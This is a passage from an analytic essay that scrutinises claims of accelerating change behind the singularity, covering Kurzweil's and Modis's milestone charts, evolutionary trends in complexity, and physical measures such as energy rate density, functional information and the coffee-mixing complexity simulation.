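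The objection works because biologists place every living species in a series of nested groups, and the smaller groups generally branched off more recently. If you list the branching points in one species' ancestry, the gaps between them will usually shrink towards the present. Modis's list of 28 great events since the Big Bang includes the first hominids, the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans. A list centred on cows could include the first ruminants instead.

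A list-maker who starts with humans and works backwards will naturally see the steps leading to humans as the main events of evolution. Kurzweil could reply that the human line deserves special attention because it led to computers. The human line did lead to computers, but we know this only by looking back from the result.

The lists also treat very different events as equal. On Modis's list, the formation of the Milky Way, the development of the wheel and the Renaissance belong to separate milestones that each count the same. Another milestone groups the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, although those events span more than 200 million years. Splitting that group would break up some of the long gaps early in the chart. Radio, electricity, cars, aeroplanes and modern physics also share a milestone, around 1900. The charts contain only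 dates, although Kurzweil writes that they show exponential growth in order and complexity.

The choice of milestones may also depend on the compiler's occupation. John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) observes that people whose lives revolve around computers and the internet have seen very rapid change, while technological change elsewhere has slowed. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the American publisher, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. Someone who works with computers would be more likely to list the World Wide Web as a milestone than to notice the lack of improvement in postal delivery times.

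### Are fifteen lists better than one?

In his book, Kurzweil responds to the charge that he chose his milestones selectively. He argues that the line does not depend on his own selection, because a chart combining fifteen lists, from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", shows the same trend. The lists differ on dates and events, which makes the line thicker but leaves it straight.

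Combining lists from different authors rebuts the accusation that Kurzweil invented the pattern by choosing convenient events. It also reduces the effect of errors that differ from author to author, such as a wrong date for a fossil.

Combining lists cannot remove a bias they all share. Fifteen people looking along a road from the same spot will all agree that the telegraph poles look closer together in the distance. The list-makers also shared a viewpoint. They wrote mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, using the same fossils and much the same scientific literature, and many were explaining how humans came to exist.

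The fifteen lists were also not entirely separate. In his endnote to the chart, Kurzweil describes thirteen lists that Modis had collected, and says that Modis supplied the exact dates for three of the sources, including Sagan and the museum. He also counts a book and one of its chapters as separate sources. Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, describes Modis's thirteen sources as twelve plus Modis himself, though one of the thirteen was a list of 25 milestones that Modis drew up with Eric Schwartz, a neuroscientist at Boston University.

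### The same milestones, the opposite forecast

Kurzweil took Modis's milestones as evidence of acceleration, but Modis used them to argue that change is about to slow down. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he tried to calculate how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance (I) as the complexity it adds (ΔC) multiplied by the time until the next milestone (ΔT), so ΔC = I/ΔT. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which makes the added complexity proportional to 1/ΔT.

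Elsewhere Modis describes complexity as a system's capacity to incorporate information, and connects it with the rate at which entropy changes. But this calculation uses only the waiting times, with no measurement of information, and it gives some strange results. The wait was 45 years for the milestone that includes the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and 1.9 billion years for the one that includes the origin of life. On this measure, the first milestone added about 42 million times as much complexity as the second.

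Modis fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. He plotted them against the number of the milestone, since the recent ones are too crowded to plot against the calendar. Each forecast of complexity then converts back into a waiting time, which gives the following dates:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
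| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential and logistic curves give very different forecasts, but they fit the past about equally well except at the last point. That point comes from the 45-year wait between the 1950 milestone and the internet in 1995. The exponential fit implies a wait of about 29 years, calculated back from the table. If Modis had counted the arrival of the personal computer in the late 1970s as a milestone, the last point would have fallen almost exactly on the exponential. Whether the data favor continued acceleration or a peak in the 1990s therefore depends on whether one recent invention counts as a milestone. Modis preferred the logistic curve, citing the quality of the fit and "common sense".

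Modis has since argued that the absence of expected milestones counts against the exponential trend. In an update of the 2002 article, he noted that the trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. By 2022 he counted five missing milestones. Modis (2012) had already pointed out that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

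On the fitted curve, each wait between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the last, so the waits add up to a finite time, and infinitely many milestones should have happened by about 2021. In calendar time, the curve is hyperbolic, a form of growth that Kurzweil rejects. Modis calls it exponential, but that is true only when it is plotted against the milestone number.

Kurzweil himself claims a slower acceleration, with the rate of major shifts doubling every decade, but his figure has the same problem. If there was one new milestone in the 45 years to 1995, growth at that pace implies about eight more by 2026. A defender would have to find eight events since 1995 as important as the internet, or say that Kurzweil's shifts are much smaller than Modis's milestones. Kurzweil could give the second reply, but then these milestones could not be used to measure the rate he has in mind.

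Culpepper, a supporter of the singularity, finds the milestones "more than plausible" and the logistic mathematics sound, but denies that the ceiling exists. He argues that populations run out of food and land, whereas there is no limit to the number of thoughts. A list of past events cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what could limit technology.

### Artificial intelligence as a milestone

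In 2025, Modis revised the study. He dropped everything before the domestication of fire, which left 14 milestones, and made artificial intelligence in 2023 the latest. He expects the next milestone of comparable importance around 2050 to 2052, based on the new fit, and suggests it could be a group of achievements in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The gaps between later milestones would be even longer.

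The 2002 study's logistic curve forecast a milestone for 2033, 38 years after the internet. In 2022 Modis suggested that it might be a cluster of advances including AI, robotics and a human mission to Mars. He now says that AI came ten years early, after 28 years, which is a sizeable miss. The exponential fit forecast a wait of 14 years. If AI in 2023 really is the next milestone, it fell between the two forecasts but closer to the logistic one.

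Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its effects significantly, which leaves him a lot of room to choose the date. His entry for 2023 is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", although social media had by then been part of everyday life for well over a decade. He had earlier treated an acquaintance's suggestion of Facebook as a case of recency bias.

Under his formula, a milestone that arrives early also raises the complexity assigned to the one before it. AI arrived sooner than he had forecast, which shortened the gap between the internet and the next milestone. This increased the complexity that the internet had supposedly added, even though the internet of 1995 had not changed.

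The revised data contain no decline. On Modis's dates, the waits since the Renaissance milestone have been 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, each shorter than the one before. The fitted peak lies at about milestone 13.7, just beyond milestone 13, the last with a known wait. The waits have, however, been shrinking by smaller proportions, from more than half to between a fifth and a little over a third. If the next wait shrank by a proportion in that recent range, the next milestone would come between 2041 and 2045. Modis's logistic curve puts it less than a dozen years later, so even the milestone's arrival might not show who was right.

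Modis reports an excellent fit, but the waits between early milestones are so long that their complexity values are close to zero, and almost any curve that starts low will match them. He notes this himself and presents it as a strength, since leaving out the earliest milestones hardly changes the result. It also means that the three-parameter curve depends mainly on five recent waits.

The sources have also become less independent. The new data combine Sagan's calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, the list by Modis and Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. ChatGPT was trained on existing writing, very probably including lists like these, so its list is more a summary of accepted opinion than new evidence. Modis also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each contributed one or two events after seeing his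 list. He took this as tacit approval of the rest.

His way of grouping events can also make a steady history look as if it were accelerating. He sorts events into time bins whose widths grow geometrically further back in time. In one version of the analysis, he takes the average date of the events in each bin as a milestone. Suppose that one important event happened every year for a thousand years, and that the bins covered ages of 1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The average ages would be about 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 years, so each milestone would be half as old as the one before it, and the result would look like Kurzweil's chart.

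The older dates have also moved. The 28-milestone list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000. The 2025 study reverses the order, putting fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at about 267,000. New research can justify such changes, and these barely affect the forecast, but they show how loosely the distant milestones are dated, even when the same person compiles both lists.

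Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed Kurzweil's series and also expects a slowdown. Modis (2026) still expects one soon, but now points to the bell-shaped curve of world population growth, reasoning that more people produce more innovation. Unlike a list of milestones, population figures do not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important.

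In the 2025 study, Modis also found that the peak of complexity coincides with the lives of the baby boomers, whom he defines as people born between 1934 and 1972. He wrote of "some kind of serendipity". Modis was born in 1943, so he is a baby boomer by that definition. Recency bias would also produce a peak at about the same time.

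## Does evolution push life towards greater complexity?

All life was once single-celled, and there are now also oak trees, octopuses and people. Kurzweil places this history on the same curve as the history of technology. But it supports a law of accelerating returns only if evolution favours complexity in some way and the rise in complexity has sped up.

To test whether evolution pushes life towards greater complexity, biologists need a measure of complexity that does not put humans at the top by definition. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, proposed counting the different types of parts an organism has, or the different types of interactions between them. This measure ignores function, so a demolished car still counts as complex. McShea accepts this because nobody knows what many body parts are for, and biologists would otherwise have to guess. He doubts that anyone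 could rank a human and a trilobite on overall complexity, since one might have more types of parts and the other more types of interactions. Singularity writers usually use "complexity" to mean the capacity to compute, which McShea's definition does not measure.

### A random walk away from the simplest life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known argument against a push towards complexity in his 1996 book *Full House*. Life had to begin near the lowest possible complexity, because nothing much simpler than the first cells could live. From there, lineages could move far only towards greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunkard who starts beside a wall and can stagger far only away from it. Even if each change was as likely to simplify an organism as to complicate it, some lineages would become much more complex while most stayed near the lower limit.

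Gould accepted that the most complex creatures have become more elaborate over time, as Miconi (2008) points out in *Evolution and Complexity*. He rejected only the idea that evolution has a general bias towards greater complexity, though critics often take him to have denied that complexity increased at all.

A small model shows how the argument works. Suppose that 1,024 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible complexity. At each step, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there when it would have moved down. On average, this gives the following results:

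| Steps | Lineages at level 1 | Average level | Highest level that at least one lineage should reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 512 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 384 | 2.19 | 5 |
| 10 | 252 | 3.08 | 11 |
| 40 | 128 | 5.58 | 21 |

After ten steps, about two-thirds of the lineages are at level 3 or below, but one has reached level 11. Someone who traced only that lineage would see ten advances in a row and might suspect a law of progress.

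The rise also slows. The average gains about 2.1 levels in the first ten steps but only 2.5 in the next thirty, because its distance from the limit grows roughly with the square root of time. If each step changed complexity by a fixed percentage instead, the levels would represent the logarithm of complexity, and growth would be much faster. Even then, a typical lineage would fall further and further behind an exponential curve.

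### Three tests for a push

McShea calls this kind of rise a passive trend, one caused by random spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, most lineages are biased towards increase.

Whether a trend is passive or driven is a separate question from whether natural selection caused it. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, explains that selection can produce a passive trend by eliminating any lineage that becomes too simple to survive. A driven trend can arise without selection if the way bodies develop makes some changes more likely than others.

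Whether a trend is driven or passive matters for forecasting. If a driven trend made primates more intelligent, it would be reasonable to expect further gains in the human lineage. If the trend was passive, a species as far from the lower limit as ours would be just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

Biologists use three tests to tell the two apart:

- They check whether the simplest members of a group have become more complex. If they have, the trend is probably driven. If they haven't, it may still be weakly driven, because a slight bias can leave some lineages at the bottom.
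- They compare ancestors with their descendants, choosing ancestors well above the lower limit. In a passive trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common. Gregory considers this the most powerful test, but fossils rarely allow anyone to identify actual ancestors.
- They look at the spread of complexity within a subgroup far from the limit. The whole group will have a long tail of complex species under either kind of trend. A subgroup should have its own tail in the same direction only if the trend is driven.

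### Backbones and limbs

McShea applied these ideas to the backbones of mammals. A backbone is a row of comparable parts, the vertebrae, which are nearly alike in most fish but vary widely in mammals. He measured several dimensions of each vertebra and corrected for the animal's size. One of his scores was the range between the largest and smallest vertebra, and another was the average difference from the mean. For example, five vertebrae with lengths of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres have a range of 4 and an average difference of 1.2, while five identical ones score zero on both.

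Mammals scored significantly higher than fish. To find out how the difference arose, McShea compared living mammals with related groups that he took to have kept the ancestral form. Increases and decreases in complexity were equally frequent, and the minimum had stayed near the fish level, which suggested a passive trend. The weakness of this design is that a living relative may not resemble the ancestor it stands in for.

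*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) compares seven models of how backbone complexity evolved, using measurements from 35 living mammals and 15 extinct relatives. On a standard score where lower is better, a random walk got −25.5, a steady upward trend did slightly worse at −20.7, and the best model got −105.6. The best model had a large step up in complexity more than 250 million years ago among the cynodonts, the group from which mammals evolved, and a smaller one much later in a group of placental mammals that includes horses, rabbits and humans.

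Jones and colleagues suggest that selection for stamina made the mammal backbone more complex. Once a muscular diaphragm had taken over much of the work of breathing, the backbone was free to specialise for running. On this account, complexity rose when an opportunity appeared and then settled around a new level, a pattern that neither Gould's random walk nor a constant push towards complexity explains.

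Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, found more support for a push towards complexity. They scored 1,136 living species on how many vertebrae each had and how evenly these were divided among the regions of the spine. A two-toed sloth with 6 neck, 23 chest and 3 lower-back vertebrae has an evenness score of 0.69, while an armadillo with 7, 9 and 5 scores 0.97. Across the family tree, increases in complexity significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. Lineages with high scores also tended to have larger increases afterwards, which is the closest thing to acceleration in any of the backbone studies.

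However, that last correlation was weak, and evenness cannot keep accelerating because its maximum is 1. The subgroup test also favoured passive processes, because skew within subgroups, the sign of a driven trend, accounted for only 25% to 32% of the total. Li and colleagues estimated the backbones of ancestors from living species, a method that Gregory describes as especially inaccurate when there is a trend.

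The answer depends greatly on how complexity is measured. Many whales have about as many chest vertebrae as lower-back vertebrae, so Li and colleagues rank them among the mammals with the most complex trunks. But whale vertebrae are highly uniform, as Jones and colleagues note, so whales would score low on McShea's measures.

The strongest case for a driven trend comes from crustaceans. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues measured how crustaceans divide their paired limbs among different functions, and found that complexity had increased in parallel in many separate lineages. Li and colleagues describe this as the only earlier study to support a driven trend. It is good evidence that evolution can push a large group of animals towards greater complexity, but it doesn't show that the same is true for the rest of life.

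### Complexity without natural selection

In 2010 McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a reason to expect evolution to push life towards greater complexity almost everywhere. Their zero-force evolutionary law applies only to systems with heredity and variation, unlike proposed laws of rising complexity that include non-living matter. If the lengths of two identical vertebrae change slightly and independently in each generation, they will diverge even without natural selection, because they can differ in many ways but match in only one. Selection may reinforce this divergence, or prevent it if the animal needs matching vertebrae.

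In this simple case, the lengths drift apart more and more slowly. If each length changes by a random amount with variance σ² per generation, the difference between them has variance 2σ²t after t generations, so its typical size is σ√(2t). A hundred times as many generations produce only ten times the typical difference.

The law predicts a driven trend, since the drift has the same direction in every lineage. Jones and colleagues listed the law as a possible cause of a steady upward trend, but that model fitted their backbone data worst. Li and colleagues found an excess of increases, which fits the law better. Both results are compatible with a weak tendency that selection often overrides.

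Constructive neutral evolution is another way for complexity to grow without being useful. Suppose that protein A does a job alone, and that protein B sticks to it by chance, with no effect. A mutation then damages A, but B holds A in shape and the cell survives. The cell now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do. Losing B would be harmful, so selection preserves it, and the same thing can happen again with a third protein. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, describe the outcome as highly integrated systems that evolution cannot easily reverse. Such a system has more parts than its ancestor but doesn't necessarily do more, so this kind of complexity would poorly support Kurzweil's idea that each stage of evolution provides better methods for the next.

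Evolution has also made many organisms simpler. Parasites often lose organs that their hosts make unnecessary, and the number of skull bones has fallen over the history of vertebrates. Some bacteria that live inside insect cells have lost most of their genes. One of them, *Carsonella ruddii*, has about 160,000 letters of DNA, compared with about 4.6 million in the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Darwin expected cases like these. He wrote in *On the Origin of Species*, in a passage that Miconi quotes, that natural selection could fit a creature to a life in which several organs would be "superfluous or useless".

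Arms races can produce elaborate features, as hosts and parasites, or predators and prey, keep evolving new ways to defeat each other. Those who believe in a general push towards complexity sometimes cite these races as evidence. But Miconi argues that lineages can gain an advantage just as readily through simplicity, so the benefits of complexity in some contests do not amount to a bias across all of life.

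### How much of the possible complexity does life use?

Dera and colleagues asked which complex shapes life has never produced. They turned pictures of 944 specimens, from bacteria to trees, into silhouettes and branching skeletons, and measured how densely each shape filled space and how uneven it was. They did the same for 15,389 artificial shapes and found that living things occupied only about 0.04% of the range. Very uneven shapes, such as a small dense body surrounded by sparse, extremely thin appendages, were almost entirely missing.

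They attribute the gap partly to physics and metabolism. A long limb breaks easily if it is thin, for example, and it has to be thick enough to hold living machinery. They also point to a bias towards simplicity in the way genes build bodies. A complex shape needs more specific instructions than a simple one, so random mutations in a complex organism will more often make it simpler than more complex.

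Such a bias need not stop maximum complexity from rising, but it implies that very complex forms will be increasingly rare. Gould's argument implies the same for a different reason. Dera and colleagues report no consensus on why maximum complexity has grown, but they think it plausible that selection, the zero-force law and constructive neutral evolution all contribute at different scales.

The 0.04% figure depends on which artificial shapes the researchers chose to draw, and flat silhouettes leave out everything inside the body, including the brain. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits on body shape than about the growth of intelligence.

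### A Moore's law for genomes?

A defender of accelerating change could reply that we should measure information rather than backbones and silhouettes. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured complexity by the length of the functional DNA in a genome, leaving out repeats. They plotted it on a logarithmic scale against the dates when major groups of organisms appeared. The points lay close to a straight line, which means exponential growth, with a doubling time of 376 million years. They compared this growth to Moore's law.

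They then extended the line back to a genome of a single DNA letter, which dated the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, plus or minus 2.5 billion years. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that bacteria had arrived from space.

Sharov and Gordon also gave reasons to expect exponential growth. Existing genes can help new ones survive, for example by making the copying of DNA more accurate. New genes usually begin as copies of old ones, so a large genome has more genes to copy. And a body with many cell types offers more uses for new genes.

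In *Moore's law and the origin of life* (2013), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci placed the paper at the border between science and pseudoscience. Marzban and colleagues objected in *Earth before life* (2014) that there are very few data for the Earth's first two billion years, and that the size of the earliest genomes is a guess based on the smallest bacterial genomes alive today. Errors in the dates also make the fitted line too flat, so it reaches a single letter of DNA too early.

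Marzban and colleagues corrected for dating errors of about 500 million years and found that the uncertainty range for the origin of life included 4.5 billion years ago, so life could have begun on Earth. Their corrected line still pointed to about 8.5 billion years ago, so they did not disprove the early date, but the data are too poor to establish it.

The choice of groups is a bigger problem when asking whether evolution pushes life towards complexity. The series runs from bacteria and other simple cells through worms and fish to mammals. Each new group is more complex than the last, so the series tracks maximum complexity, which also rises in a passive trend. Sharov and Gordon themselves estimate a doubling time of 756 million years in bacteria and 1,080 million in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

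The measure also shows no difference between a mouse and a human, which is the comparison that matters most to an argument for the singularity. Sharov and Gordon therefore turned to other quantities. Brain size in human ancestors doubled about every 3 million years, the number of Chinese characters every 825 years, and patents and scientific papers every 15 to 25 years. These doubling times get much shorter, but each is for a different quantity, so the apparent acceleration could come entirely from the change in what was measured.

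Sharov and Gordon expect the complexity of civilisation to keep doubling about every 20 years, not to reach a singularity. They doubt the doubling time will shrink much further, because of falling birth rates, environmental damage and the threat of war.

### A push need not mean acceleration

Suppose that lineages in the earlier model moved up 60% of the time and down 40%. Well above the lower limit, average complexity would rise by 0.2 levels per step. This driven trend would be linear. For the rise to accelerate, the bias would have to strengthen or the steps would have to become larger as complexity grew. Sharov and Gordon propose feedbacks that might cause this, but evidence that most lineages are biased towards greater complexity would not confirm their proposal.

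Evolution's push towards greater complexity can also stop. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, demonstrated this in Polyworld, a computer simulation in which creatures with small neural networks find food, fight and mate. They ran it ten times with natural selection, then ran ten matching versions in which births and deaths happened at the same moments but the creatures that reproduced or died were chosen at random. Their measure of complexity was high when the parts of a creature's network both specialised and worked together.

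For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. Then the creatures became good enough at surviving, and selection began to hold complexity in place by removing further changes. By about step 7,000, the runs without selection had caught up. Complexity stayed roughly level in seven of the ten runs with selection until the end, at step 30,000, but jumped late in the other three. Polyworld offers far fewer ways of living than the Earth does, so its plateaus may be unusually long.

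Some fossils show a similar pattern. McShea reports that the average and maximum number of limb types in free-living aquatic arthropods rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years, then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests that the trend was driven while it lasted. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the seams between shell chambers became more intricate over the first half of the group's history, after which the maximum intricacy levelled off and the average fell slightly.

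Some transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, accepted Gould's argument soon after he published it. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick raised it, along with McShea's results, on the Extropians mailing list in *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (1997). Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology, replied under the same title (1997) that Gould's argument made perfect sense. Hanson still expected that "some of our descendants will be gods", simply because such a state is possible and some path leads to it.

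The next day Broderick called the argument solid but said it had little bearing on culture, because the singularity, which Broderick called the Spike, would come from human minds and ideas rather than from competition between genes. This reply keeps the forecast but gives up the claim that biology and culture follow a single curve, so the history of life can no longer be used as evidence for the forecast. Hanson doubted that culture was an exception, and argued that the more often biologists looked for a bias towards complexity and failed to find one, the more likely it was that the evolution of ideas had no such bias either.

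## Can complexity in the universe grow without limit?

If evolution has no general tendency towards greater complexity, a defender of universal acceleration can look for one in physics. Two proposals apply the idea of rising complexity to stars and minerals as well as living things, each with a different measure of complexity.

### Energy flow per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. He distrusts information measures, partly because an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, divides the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts by its mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms and gets 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Other systems score much higher:

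| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Leaf during photosynthesis | about 1 |
| Human body | about 2 |
| Human brain | about 20 |
| Modern society | about 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to jet aircraft | 10 to 3,000 |

Chaisson's complexity scores rise roughly exponentially when plotted against the date each kind of system appeared, and they rise fastest in human culture. The curve resembles Kurzweil's single curve for all of history, but Chaisson thinks it is probably the sum of countless S-curves, and he does not claim that the growth is endless. The Sun's score will rise to about 0.01 when it becomes a red giant, then fall to zero after it burns out.

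One objection to measuring complexity by energy rate density is that a large flow of energy need not mean much complexity. A jet aircraft can have an energy rate density 150 times that of a brain, and a 50-gram candle that gives off 70 watts has one of 1,400 watts per kilogram. Chaisson replies that each kind of system has an optimal range, and that too much energy destroys the system. That may be true, but a candle burns stably at 1,400 watts per kilogram, so we need some other test of complexity to rank it below a brain.

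The measure also fits badly with the claim that computing becomes more efficient. If engineers build a chip that weighs the same and does the same work with half the power, its score halves.

The energy flow through a civilisation on Earth could not grow for very long either. Chaisson puts humanity's energy use at about 19 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so fewer than 13 doublings would make our waste heat as large as the heat from the Sun.

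### A law of increasing functional information

The second proposal comes from a team that includes the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong. It uses functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003 to measure how rare an ability is. Let F be the fraction of all possible arrangements of a system's parts that perform some task at least as well as a given arrangement. The functional information of that arrangement is −log₂F bits.

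For example, RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible chains of ten blocks. If 1,024 of them bind a certain molecule tightly enough, each has 10 bits of functional information for that task. If only one does, it has 20 bits.

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes that functional information increases whenever many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. The paper uses "function" broadly enough that a mineral can count as selected because it is stable. About 20 minerals condensed around ancient stars, and the Earth now has more than 5,900.

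Part of this law is true almost by definition. If a process keeps whatever performs a task best, performance at that task should improve, and better performers are usually rarer. The law adds to this only if someone can measure the increase in systems where it wasn't obvious beforehand, and critics see measurement as its main weakness. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), Sara Walker of Arizona State University doubted that anyone could test the law objectively, and asked what one would look for in an experiment. Hazen conceded that nobody can calculate the functional information of a single living cell. He compared the problem to the asteroid belt, where engineers can't calculate the exact motions either but can approximate them well enough to steer spacecraft through. The comparison is limited, because engineers can check their approximations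 against the asteroids' actual motions.

Wong and colleagues do suggest one observation, a search for graphene on Saturn's moon Titan. Some of Titan's acetylene may have turned into graphene, a form of carbon that stores hydrogen and could help replenish the methane in the moon's atmosphere. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would fit the law, but chemists would first want to rule out an ordinary chemical explanation.

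Different functions are also hard to combine into one history of complexity. In a passage quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen imagines one system that can survive situations A, B and C and another that can survive C, D and E. Neither is more complex than the other in any absolute sense, although a system that could survive all five would be more complex than both.

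Even if the law is correct, it doesn't imply growth without limit. A system with N possible arrangements can have at most log₂N bits of functional information. In the laboratory, Szostak repeatedly selected and mutated RNA chains that bound to a target, and the best ones approached this maximum. Longer chains raise the maximum, but only by two bits per added nucleotide.

Wong, Bartlett and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that atoms and minerals appear to be bounded and that their complexity may level off. They called life perhaps the only known system that is truly open-ended. Their earlier paper had allowed that life may only seem open-ended, because it has explored so little of an enormous range of possibilities. It also noted that a frozen planet would almost stop producing new minerals. The law gives no rate of increase, so it doesn't establish whether the increase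 accelerates.

### Cream in coffee

Physics also gives a reason to expect complexity to fall eventually. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends to rise in a closed system until it reaches a maximum. Cream poured on coffee is easy to describe when it is a separate layer and when it is fully mixed, but the swirls and tendrils that may form in between take far more words to describe.

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) tried to measure this with a simulated cup. They filled the top half of a square grid with cream and the bottom half with coffee. At each step, the program swapped a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee cells.

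They then made two measurements:

- **Entropy.** They saved the whole grid as a file and compressed it with an ordinary program, gzip. Patterns compress well and random data do not, so a larger compressed file means higher entropy.
- **Apparent complexity.** They first blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it. They sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and compressed the result. Blurring removes random detail, so the size of this file should reflect only large-scale structure.

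The files for the full grid and the blurred picture are both small at the start. By the end, the full grid is random and its file is large, but the blurred picture is an even grey and its file is small again. If tendrils form on the way, the blurred picture's file should grow and then shrink while the full grid's file keeps growing.

The researchers found this rise and fall, but it also appeared in a control version where it should not have. In the control, cream particles could pass through one another, and the researchers proved that no large-scale structure ever forms. All the cells in a row have the same expected amount of cream. The grid's size and the number of steps are therefore enough to calculate the blurred picture, so its shortest description stays very short. The control's apparent complexity came from rounding. Tiny fluctuations along the border between cream and coffee pushed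 cells back and forth between two categories, which made the border look ragged. When Aaronson and colleagues used more shades and smoothed small differences within each row, the control's curve flattened, but the main model's curve still had a bump.

The remaining bump was probably an error too. In a June 2014 update to his blog post of the same title, Aaronson reported that the mathematician Brent Werness had found a serious mistake. A 2009 theorem by Thomas Liggett implies that the main model never becomes complex either. Aaronson still defended the general idea and the way of measuring it, but he withdrew the cup as an example because randomly moving particles that merely get in each other's way do not produce tendrils. He suggested a model in which the tip of a tendril wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail of cream.

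The result also depends on the measure. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) describes a similar simulation, in which a gas spreads from half of a box to fill all of it. The gas's complexity, calculated from the symmetry of its pattern, did rise and then fall.

The discussion under Aaronson's post includes a better illustration of complexity between order and disorder. In a standard model of a magnet, all the atoms line up at very low temperatures and point in random directions at high ones. At one temperature in between, they form patches of every size, which blurring does not remove. Carroll called this a very good example, though it shows complexity changing with temperature rather than time.

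The general argument holds without the coffee cup example. The early universe was smooth, and physicists expect it to end as a thin, even scatter of particles in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. Galaxies and planets exist only in between. This is a good reason to think that the universe's complexity will fall one day, but we can't infer from it how high complexity will peak or when.

### Is complexity the rate at which entropy grows?

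Modis tries to locate the peak of complexity with a formula. He defines entropy S as a system's information content and complexity C as its capacity to take in information at a given time. He concludes that C = dS/dt, so complexity is the rate at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when entropy is halfway up. He cites the coffee simulation as quantitative support, although Aaronson had withdrawn it eight years earlier.

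The formula fails in simple cases. When two still liquids mix only by diffusion, the mixed layer between them widens with the square root of time. Until that layer reaches the edge of the cup, the entropy gained by mixing also grows as √t, so its rate of growth is proportional to 1/√t and is highest at the beginning, when the cup consists of two neat layers. Aaronson made the related point, in the discussion of his post, that a system can use up its free energy, the energy available to do work, at a rate that peaks and then falls without ever forming an interesting structure.

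The formula also gives a strange result when the Earth is compared with the Moon. Both produce entropy mainly by absorbing sunlight and giving off heat. The Moon reflects less sunlight but radiates from hotter ground, and by a rough calculation it produces about nine-tenths as much entropy per square metre as the Earth. If entropy production measured complexity, the Moon would be nearly as complex per square metre as the Earth.

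Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, also proposes entropy production as a more measurable replacement for complexity. Modis puts the maximum at about the present, but Lineweaver puts the cosmic maximum of entropy production about 10⁻³⁵ seconds after the Big Bang, before there were any atoms. He puts the next highest peak 9 to 11 billion years ago, when giant black holes were forming fastest. He concludes that entropy production has no steady upward trend in the universe as a whole, and he claims one only for living things.

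The larger difficulty is that the Earth is an open system. It takes in sunlight and sheds heat into space, so its complexity can rise while entropy rises elsewhere. The Sun should keep shining for about another five billion years. Modis accepts that his milestones cover the history of an open system, so they are his only evidence for a peak near the present.

### A ceiling that takes far longer to reach

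By some measures, complexity keeps rising long after entropy has levelled off. The clearest example is the circuit complexity of a quantum state, which is the smallest number of basic operations, called gates, needed to prepare it from a simple starting state. In *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity* (2018), Adam Brown and Leonard Susskind conjectured that this complexity grows steadily for an exponentially long time and then reaches a ceiling. Jonas Haferkamp and colleagues proved a version of this in *Linear Growth of Quantum Circuit Complexity* (2022), for circuits of randomly chosen gates and states that must be prepared exactly.

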